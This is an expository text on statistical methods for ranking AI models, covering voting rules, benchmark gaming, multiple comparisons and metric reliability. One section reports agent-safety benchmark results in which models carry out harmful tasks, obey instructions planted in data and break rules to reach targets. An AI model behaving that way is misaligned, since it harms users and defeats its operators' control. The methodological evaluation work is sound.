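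Arrow's fourth condition is the easiest to give up, because real rankings don't take every possible form. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) describes three patterns under which majority voting gives a consistent order, and adding models doesn't change the order of the existing ones. The first is *single-peakedness*, which means the models can be placed along a line so that each ranking puts one model first and the others lower the further they lie from it in either direction. For example, if the line runs from most cautious to most compliant, one test might rank a cautious model first and another a moderate one, but no test would rank both extremes above a model in the middle. The other two patterns are group-separability, where models split into groups that each ranking keeps together, and a limit on how much the rankings may differ from one another.

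They tested the idea on 57 exam subjects in HELM, using measures such as accuracy and response time as the voters. Single-peakedness held in every subject for 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, or 41%. A search for failures found majority cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, and in 44 it found cases where adding a model reversed the order of two others. The search did not measure how often an evaluator with a given set of measures would meet such a failure. The figures also can't be applied to a set of safety benchmarks, because the voters were different measures of the same answers. An evaluator can check for cycles by counting the majority for each pair of models.

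### How easily developers can game each rule

A developer might train a model on a benchmark's own questions. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tests a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top, repeated this for every model on two leaderboards, and took the median:

| Rule | 57 exam subjects, 22 models | 24 reasoning tasks, 4,507 models |
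|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |
| Majority on each pair | not listed here | 12 (50%) |

Under majority voting, a model needs to win only about half the tests. If scores are averaged, a very large gain on a few tests can make up for mediocre results on the others. Mean win rate limits what a model can gain from any one test, because the most it can do is beat every rival. The developer therefore has to train on nearly all the tests.

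The calculation assumes that training on a test raises the model's score to the maximum, and it covers only this kind of cheating. Perlitz and colleagues note that a developer can also raise a model's win rate, without improving the model, by submitting many slightly worse copies of it. So although mean win rate is the hardest of these rules to exploit through training, it is among the easiest to exploit through submissions. An organisation that chooses which models to include can exclude such copies, but a leaderboard open to anyone may not be able to.

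### Twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks

Combining benchmarks makes most sense if they agree to some extent about which models are safer. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four benchmarks to find out. One model, Llama 4 Maverick, couldn't complete AgentHarm, so the main analysis covers eleven:

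| Benchmark | What counts as a failure | Trials per model | Failure rates, eleven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Carrying out a harmful task | 50 | 4% to 74% |
| AgentDojo | Obeying instructions planted in data | 250 | 40% to 100% |
| InjecAgent | Obeying instructions planted in data | 50 | 0% to 2% |
| ODCV-Bench | Breaking rules to reach a target | 78–80 | 12% to 67% |

Some models ranked very differently from one benchmark to another. Grok 4.20 was the least safe on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench, but its failure rate on AgentDojo was 100%.

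To measure overall agreement, Li and colleagues used Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. They found a $W$ of 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94. With $n$ rankings, the average correlation between pairs of rankings is

$$\bar r = \frac{nW - 1}{n - 1}$$

Four unrelated rankings have an average correlation of zero, which gives a $W$ of 0.25. A $W$ of 0.10 corresponds to an average correlation of −0.2, so the benchmarks disagreed slightly more than expected by chance. The p-value means that 94% of sets of unrelated rankings would agree at least this well. The exact $W$ may depend on how the calculation handled ties. If tied models receive their average rank, the published scores give a $W$ of about 0.15, or 0.19 with the standard correction for ties. Neither value suggests agreement.

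Li and colleagues conclude that the choice of benchmark changes the safety ranking, and they consider this consistent with the benchmarks measuring independent kinds of safety. An evaluator should ask how much of the disagreement could be noise before accepting that interpretation.

On InjecAgent, ten of the eleven models had no failures and Grok had one. A model with no failures in 50 trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 6%, so the benchmark provides almost no information about the order of these models. It does separate them from Llama 4 Maverick, which failed 42% of the time, but the calculation of $W$ excluded that model.

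AgentHarm clearly separates only Grok from the rest. The other ten models have failure rates between 4% and 20%, or two to ten failures each. If the trials were independent, sampling noise would account for nearly 60% of the variance in their rates. Two rankings based on scores this noisy can look unrelated even if the true rates agree fairly well. GPT-5.4, which tied for the lowest failure rate on AgentHarm, was also the judge.

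The other two benchmarks are more informative. Among the same ten models, noise would explain about 30% of the variance on ODCV-Bench and 1% on AgentDojo. Rankings from four of AgentDojo's five simulated workplaces also agreed well, with rank correlations (Kendall's $\tau$) of 0.76 to 0.92. Only five models completed the fifth. Yet the correlation between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench was −0.53. Noise alone is unlikely to explain this, because noise of this size would lower a Pearson correlation of 0.8 between the true rates only to about 0.7.

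The negative correlation between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench has a p-value of 0.016, which isn't significant after correction for the six pairs of benchmarks. The evidence against close agreement between the two is therefore stronger than the evidence for a true negative correlation. The relationships between the other pairs remain largely uncertain.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had a 100% failure rate on AgentDojo but 0% on InjecAgent, which tests the same risk. Li and colleagues explain the AgentDojo results by saying that highly capable agents follow every instruction, including planted ones. That doesn't explain why the same models ignored all the planted instructions on InjecAgent.

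A reversed scale would produce the same pattern. The paper calculates the AgentDojo failure rate as one minus a "security" score. If that score already counted successful attacks, the AgentDojo ranking would be reversed. Correcting it would raise the tie-corrected $W$ from 0.19 to 0.56, with a p-value of about 0.01, and the main result would become evidence of agreement. The agreement between workplaces would be the same either way. The scores alone don't show whether the scale is reversed, but reading a few transcripts from the models listed at 100% would.

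### Ties, rank intervals and many comparisons

An evaluator could make rank-based rules less sensitive to noise by counting small gaps as ties. The company in the running example regards a model as clearly worse only if its rate is more than 3 points higher. With that margin, every comparison on benchmarks 2 to 5 in the invented table is a tie. The Borda order becomes P, Q, R, S, which matches the order by mean, so S ranked well under the original rule only because of gaps that the company considers unimportant.

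A margin based on statistical significance is harder to use. P may not differ significantly from Q, nor Q from R, even though P is significantly safer than R. Sorting these models into tiers therefore means separating two that don't differ significantly.

Testing every pair also produces false alarms. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. At the usual 5% level, at least one of the six pairs showed a significant difference in 19% of runs. The Bonferroni correction for six pairs reduced this to 4%. Holm's correction also keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, and it can detect more real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by that number minus one, and so on, stopping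 at the first p-value above its threshold.

The August 2026 study then applied these methods to six models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 1,497 shared questions from MMLU-Pro. Five of the 15 model pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after correction with either method. One of the three was borderline, since an alternative analysis gave it a p-value of 0.0034, just above the cutoff of 0.0033.

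Mandujano Reyes recommends starting with a single test of whether all the models are equal. The test gave a p-value of 0.0005 here, so at least some of the differences are real, but it doesn't show which ones. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections control false alarms without this first step.

The pairwise results also give each model a *rank interval*. Its best possible rank is one more than the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus those significantly worse. The paper reports a typical paired standard error of 1.28 points. If that applies to every pair, the three largest gaps are the ones that remain significant, and the intervals are:

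| Model | Accuracy | Rank | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 29.1% | 1 | 1–4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 27.8% | 2 | 1–5 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 27.1% | 3 | 1–6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 25.5% | 4 | 1–6 |
| Yi-6B | 25.3% | 5 | 2–6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 23.8% | 6 | 3–6 |

Even with nearly 1,500 questions, the model in first place could really be fourth, and the two in the middle could be anywhere.

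The company's twelve models form 66 pairs. With 500 prompts and a paired standard error of 0.97 points, a gap of 1.9 points is statistically significant for a single comparison chosen in advance. The Bonferroni correction for 66 comparisons raises that threshold to 3.3 points, which would leave most of the ranking unresolved.

To choose a model, the company only needs to know that the one with the lowest observed rate isn't more than 3 points worse than the safest one. Whichever model is truly safest, only the eleven others can overtake it by luck, and only errors in one direction matter. After correcting for eleven one-sided comparisons, the company can be 95% confident that its choice is at most about 2.5 points worse than the safest model, even though it can't say which model is best. If the models' scores have a correlation of only 0.2, this limit rises to 3.2 points, and the company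 would need somewhat more than 500 prompts to stay within the margin.

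## Testing candidate metrics and rules on held-out data

The company has several defensible ways to turn the same responses into a ranking. It can use the binary label or a graded score, weight the ten hazards equally or unequally, and judge a model by its average or its worst hazard. The examples so far used invented correlations and spreads to compare such options. An evaluator who doesn't know the real values can try each option on older models whose harmful-response rates are well established, and see which ranks them correctly.

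### The procedure step by step

1. Fix the reference score, such as human labels on 5,000 responses from each model. An evaluator who waits until the results are in can pick the reference that favours a preferred candidate.
2. List the candidates, including the rule already in use. The best of twenty owes more to luck than the best of three, and nobody can allow for that luck without knowing how many candidates there were.
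3. Divide the data into a part for choosing and a part for confirming. Keep all wordings of a request in the same part, and keep each model, ideally each developer's whole range of models, in one part. Otherwise a candidate tuned on one wording or one model will look good on its close relatives.
4. From the choosing part, draw many samples of the size that the real evaluation will have. Testing on 5,000 prompts would favour the binary label, although the graded score does better at 100.
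5. Score each candidate against the reference, by decision accuracy for a ranking and by squared error for a limit. A judge that adds 1.4 points to every model's rate does well on decision accuracy but badly on squared error.
6. Choose the best candidate, but replace the existing rule only if the lead exceeds a margin set in advance.
7. Test the chosen candidate once on the confirming part. An evaluator who sees a disappointing result and tries another candidate has turned the confirming part into more data for choosing.

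The reference should come from different prompts than the samples, so that the two don't share errors.

Twelve models is a small set to split. If the company uses eight to choose a metric and four to confirm the choice, those four form only six pairs. For a metric with a true decision accuracy of 75%, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about 20 percentage points, so the test can detect little besides a complete failure. The company could instead use all twelve to choose and confirm the choice on the next models released, which would also show whether it holds for a new generation of models.

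Evaluators who think of a question only after seeing the data should say so when they report the answer. For example, *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026), which covers a benchmark of voice agents, treats the verdicts of one test as confirmatory and calls its other analyses descriptive or exploratory.

### Split-half reliability and discriminative power

An evaluator with no reference score can still measure how stable a metric is. To compute *split-half reliability*, the evaluator divides the prompts at random into two halves, scores every model on each half, and correlates the two sets of scores across models. Each half has only half the prompts, so the correlation $r$ understates the reliability of the full benchmark. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

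$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

The evaluator then averages over many random splits. All wordings of a request must go in the same half. Otherwise, the halves share some prompt noise and $R$ comes out too high.

*Discriminative power* is the share of model pairs between which the metric finds a statistically significant difference. For the two invented metrics from the crossover example, at 500 prompts and without pairing, the figures are:

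| | Binary label | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| Split-half reliability | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Discriminative power | 19% | 67% |
| Significant differences that point the wrong way | 5% | 18% |
| Decision accuracy | 75% | 74% |

The graded score is far more stable on both measures but orders slightly fewer pairs correctly. The surrogate-quality formula shows why, because it multiplies each metric's noise-free correlation with the target (0.95 for the binary label and 0.70 for the graded score) by $\sqrt{R}$. Split-half reliability and discriminative power don't measure that correlation, because neither calculation uses the target.

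A metric can therefore be almost perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Scoring models by the length of their replies, for example, would produce nearly the same ranking in both halves. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) gives an example from speech analysis, where software that makes the same tracking error every time makes it in both halves, so the error does not change the reliability. On a safety benchmark, a judge that consistently mistakes one model's polite refusals for compliance would have the same effect.

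*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examined metrics for sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people may be able to interpret. One metric, SCR, had a standard deviation of only 3–6% of its mean across random seeds. But in a separate test, scores on a version of SCR got worse as the autoencoders trained, which the paper calls a clear red flag. This kind of check doesn't need a reference score, only systems whose correct order is obvious. For example, a safety evaluator could compare a model with a copy that has had its refusal training removed.

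Low reliability can also mean that the models hardly differ. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared 40 automated judges on random halves of its data. On one dataset, the judges' rankings in the two halves were unrelated because the true differences between judges were much smaller than the noise. On three other tasks, the same measure gave correlations of 0.74 to 0.97 between halves. Before rejecting a metric as unreliable, an evaluator should check whether another metric separates the same models better.

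### Agreement with human labels

Human labels can reveal errors that repeat in every half of the data. The share of responses on which the judge and people agree is the simplest measure, but it is misleading when few responses are harmful. If 5% of responses are harmful, a judge that calls everything safe agrees with people 95% of the time. Its sensitivity is zero because it misses every harmful response, and its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is also zero.

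Agreement also depends on what the evaluator compares. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) scored the novelty of creative writing with a language-model judge and with a formula based on text similarity. Across 60 combinations of model, dataset and sampling method, the average scores had a correlation of 0.91. Among ten responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.38. A metric like this may be good enough to rank models but not to choose which responses people should check.

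People can label only so many responses, so *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) selects which ones they label. It draws 20 random subsets, measures how well the judge agrees with other language models on each, and picks the subset where that agreement is closest to its value on the full data. Across 15 datasets, labeling this subset estimated the judge's agreement with people with 18.7% less error on average than labeling a random one. The method accepts some bias in return for lower variance. It works only if the judge's disagreements with other models resemble its disagreements with people. They would not if all the models had the same blind spot.

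### Origins in information retrieval

These tests come from research on search engines, where queries take the place of prompts and people judge which documents are relevant. In *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, Buckley and Voorhees (2000) measured how often common metrics lead to wrong conclusions. Precision at 30, the share of relevant documents among the first 30 results, had about twice the average error rate of average precision, which also accounts for the order of the results. They advised using at least 25 queries, preferably 50, and many more than 50 for Precision at 10 unless the difference between two systems is very large. Precision at 10 only counts the relevant documents in the top ten, so it uses little of the information in each result list, much as a binary label uses little of the information in each response.

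The same two researchers proposed the swap method, which counts how often separate sets of queries put two systems in opposite orders. *Evaluating evaluation metrics based on the bootstrap* (Sakai, 2006) introduced discriminative power as an alternative. A later paper, *Evaluating Information Retrieval Metrics Based on Bootstrap Hypothesis Tests*, applied it to seven metrics on four data sets and called the swap method somewhat ad hoc. Sakai's original software tests each pair of systems separately. NTCIR, a Japanese project that runs shared tests of search systems, recommends on its website a newer tool that tests all pairs together, which limits false alarms.

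Chen and Sakai (2023) used both kinds of test on aggregation rules in *A Meta-Evaluation of C/W/L/A Metrics*. They combined six models of how people read a results page with up to seven rules for adding up what a reader gains from it. A rule that counts only the best document usually did poorly at both ranking systems consistently across separate sets of queries and telling systems apart. A worst-category score, which also depends on a single result, is unstable for the same reason. Chen and Sakai add that stability doesn't show whether a metric measures what researchers want it to.

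*Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics* (Liu, Zhou and Wilson, 2021) tested stability and agreement with users separately. METEOR and BERTScore, which compare a system's reply with a reference answer, had better discriminative power than most other metrics. But the existing metrics correlated only weakly with users' preferences.

### Ranking metrics by the human labels they save

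An evaluator who plans to combine a judge with some human labels, as in prediction-powered inference, needs a different test. The human labels remove the judge's average bias, so the test should measure how much the judge reduces the estimate's variance. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, August 2026) turns this into a score for metrics, the *Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio* (PPSR).

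For two systems $p$ and $q$, let $Y_p - Y_q$ be the difference between their human scores on one input and $F_p - F_q$ the difference between their automatic scores. PPSR is the squared correlation of the two differences across inputs, averaged over all pairs of systems:

$$\text{PPSR} = \operatorname*{average}_{p<q}\; \mathrm{corr}\big(Y_p - Y_q,\; F_p - F_q\big)^2$$

A PPSR of 0.4 means that an evaluator using the metric needs about 40% fewer human labels to reach the same precision, if automatic scores are far more plentiful than human ones. In the running illustration, using the judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity would reduce the human labels needed to compare two models at a true rate of 5% by about 61%, if the models' results are independent. With a specificity of 95%, the reduction would be about 41%.

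Gao and colleagues tested the approach on six machine-translation datasets, each with 11 to 17 systems, 25 to 35 automatic metrics and about 1,100 to 2,000 inputs. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 inputs with human scores and 800 with only automatic scores. When they used one language-model metric alone, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Combining that metric with the human scores brought coverage close to 95% and gave narrower intervals than the human scores alone.

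They then compared PPSR with other ways of rating metrics. Depending on the dataset, 82–91% of pairs of metrics differed significantly when rated by PPSR, 65–88% when rated by the correlation between systems' average human and automatic scores, and 57–78% when rated by soft pairwise accuracy, which recent translation competitions have used. PPSR's ranking of the metrics also changed least when they recalculated the rankings from fewer inputs.

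These results again measure stability, and Gao and colleagues say they don't make PPSR a replacement for the other ratings. Squaring the correlation discards its sign, so a judge that called every harmful response safe and every safe one harmful would get a perfect PPSR. That does no harm if human labels always accompany the judge, but if the company later uses the judge alone, every label will be wrong. The tests also covered only translation, where scores vary much more from one input to the next than harm labels do when 5% of responses are labeled harmful.

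### Telling noise from real disagreement

When two metrics rank the same models differently, the cause may be noise or a difference in what they measure. Split-half reliability can distinguish these causes. If two metrics have reliabilities $R_A$ and $R_B$ and independent errors, their expected correlation can't exceed $\sqrt{R_A R_B}$, even if they measure the same thing. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90 limit the expected correlation to 0.85. Dividing the observed correlation by this ceiling estimates the correlation without noise. The paper recommends also reporting the observed value, because dividing by a low ceiling amplifies noise and can give a result above 1.

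*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published tests of language-model persuasiveness on the same fifteen models, with sample sizes chosen in advance to reach a reliability of about 0.90. Eight tests had split-half reliabilities of 0.82 to 0.99. The ninth had a reliability of 0.74, and the paper left it out of most of the analysis.

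The average correlation between the eight rankings was only 0.25. Correcting for noise raised it to 0.29, even with each reliability set to the low end of its interval, which makes the correction as large as possible. If noise had been the main cause of the low correlation, the correction would have raised it far more. The size of the agreement is uncertain, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.50 after allowing for the choice of models, but even the upper end is below 0.7, a common standard for two measures of one concept.

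Much of the disagreement came from differences in what the tests measured. One test, which asks a model to convince another model of a false claim, had a reliability of 0.98, but its ranking largely reflected how often each model declined the task (the correlation between declining and the score was −0.81). GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false claim in 64% of its texts, but when it argued for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63% across models. Counting only texts that supported the claim raised this test's average agreement with the others from −0.26 to 0.38.

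The original score measures how the model behaves as deployed, while the restricted score is closer to a measure of ability. The original score would mislead an evaluator who wanted to know what a model could do without its safeguards, regardless of the number of prompts used.

### Noise in the reference score

The reference score has its own sampling noise, which makes every candidate look worse than it is. If the reference comes from 2,000 human-labelled responses per model, its reliability in the running illustration is $1/(1+400/2000)$, or 0.83. At 100 prompts, the graded score has a true correlation of 0.63 with the harmful-response rate, but its expected correlation with the reference is $0.63 \times \sqrt{0.83} = 0.57$. Its decision accuracy is 72% but appears to be 69%.

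To correct for this, the evaluator divides the observed correlation by only the square root of the reference's reliability. Dividing by the square root of the candidate's reliability as well would estimate how the candidate would do with unlimited prompts, but the company wants to know how it will do with 100. If scores are roughly normal, the evaluator can convert an observed decision accuracy $a$ to a correlation using the formula $\sin(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2}))$, correct that correlation in the same way, and convert the result back to a decision accuracy.

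The average squared difference between a candidate and the reference includes the variance of the reference, so the correction for squared error is to subtract that variance. For 2,000 labels at a 5% rate, the variance is about 0.24 squared percentage points. A candidate that differs from the reference by a root mean square of 1.2 points therefore has a true error of about 1.1 points.

Independent noise in the reference lowers all candidates' correlations with it by the same factor, so their expected order doesn't change. Noise that the reference shares with the candidates can change the order, which is why the reference needs its own prompts. Even with separate prompts, a reference built with one judge favours candidates that use the same judge.

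Human reviewers also disagree. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, found that rankings of search systems hardly changed when different people judged the documents, even though their judgements differed substantially. TREC, the evaluation series that supplied the data, reports in its summary *Stability of Laboratory Tests* that the average Kendall correlation between the rankings was 0.938, so about 97% of system pairs kept their order. Reviewers of harmful responses may not be as interchangeable, particularly if some are stricter about a style of answer that one model gives more often. The evaluator can check this by ranking the models separately under each reviewer's labels.

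### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose the company tests eight candidates that all have a true decision accuracy of 75%. With twelve models there are 66 pairs. If the pairs were independent, each observed accuracy would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{66}} \approx 0.053$$

The highest of eight independent normal values is on average 1.42 standard errors above the mean, so the winner would appear to score $0.75 + 1.42 \times 0.053$, or about 83%. On new data it would score 75%.

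But the pairs aren't independent, because each model appears in eleven of them. If a model happens to score badly under a candidate, it can fall below several others at once. For roughly normal scores, the standard error is about 8.5 points instead of 5.3, and the 66 pairs carry as much information as 26 independent ones. The best of eight independent candidates would then average about 87%. In practice the candidates' errors are correlated, since all of them can easily order a set of widely separated models. If the correlation is 0.5, the best candidate averages about 84%.

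The evaluator can estimate this uncertainty by resampling models rather than pairs. The evaluator draws twelve models with replacement from the original twelve, drops any pair that sets a model against its own copy, recalculates every candidate's accuracy, and repeats this many times. Resampling the 66 pairs directly would give an error of about 5.3 points and make the winner look more secure than it is. If the sample of prompts is small, the evaluator should resample prompts too, as Mangla does for test items and human participants together. An evaluator who will only ever rank these twelve models can hold them fixed, but one choosing a rule for future models has to account for which models were sampled.

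The evaluator can measure the selection error by repeating the whole selection in each resample and testing the winner on the models left out. The evaluator can also compare the result with what the best candidate would achieve by chance. Dementaviciute and colleagues did this when they tried eighteen ways of grouping their eight reliable tests. Several groupings seemed to explain which tests agreed, with p-values of 0.021 to 0.037. They then shuffled the group labels thousands of times, applying each shuffle to all eighteen groupings at once, and the p-values rose to between 0.23 and 0.39. If eighteen groupings were independent and meaningless, at least one would pass the 5% threshold 60% of the time.

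When candidates nearly tie, evaluators should choose the simpler rule or the one already in use. If eight candidates, including the existing rule, are equally good, the existing rule will score highest only one time in eight, so an evaluator who always adopts the top scorer will usually change the rule for no benefit. Each change makes new scores harder to compare with old ones, which does much more harm than keeping a rule that is really one point worse. The existing rule's score is also less biased, because nobody picked that rule for its result on this data.

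### The choice at 100 and at 5,000 prompts

Suppose the company learns that 55% of its users' harmful requests fall under one hazard and 5% under each of the other nine. It changes its target quantity to the harmful-response rate over that mix. Its current rule uses the binary label and weights hazards equally. The alternatives use a graded score, weight hazards by prevalence, or do both. The company decides in advance that each change to the current rule must raise decision accuracy by at least 3 points.

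As before, the models' average rates have a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Each model's rate on a single hazard also varies by a further 1.5 points around its general level. The true equally weighted and prevalence-weighted rates then have a correlation of 0.84. As in the earlier example with these weights, the weighted total has 3.25 times the sampling variance of the plain average. If the graded score's spread divides between hazards in the same way, the true decision accuracies are:

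| Candidate | 100 prompts | 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Binary label, equal weights (current rule) | 62% | 78% |
| Binary label, weights by prevalence | 60% | 84% |
| Graded score, equal weights | 68% | 70% |
| Graded score, weights by prevalence | 69% | 75% |
| Choice | Graded score, equal weights | Binary label, weights by prevalence |

With 100 prompts, the company should change the metric and keep the weights. The graded score adds 6 points, but weighting by prevalence would add only about one more, because most of the score would then depend on ten prompts. With 5,000 prompts, the company should keep the metric and change the weights. The heavily weighted category now has 500 prompts, so weighting by prevalence adds 6 points, and the graded score's weaker link to the target outweighs the benefit of its low noise.

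The company would have to estimate these accuracies, and twelve models are too few to do that well. If the candidates' errors have a correlation of 0.5, each 6-point lead in a single comparison would have a standard error of about 10 points with 100 prompts and 7 points with 5,000. Establishing such a lead would take about 100 models with 100 prompts, or 50 models with 5,000. Averaging over many samples of prompts would reduce these figures somewhat, but it wouldn't reduce the error that comes from having few models. Until the company has reference scores for many more models, an observed lead of 6 points isn't a good enough reason to abandon its current rule.
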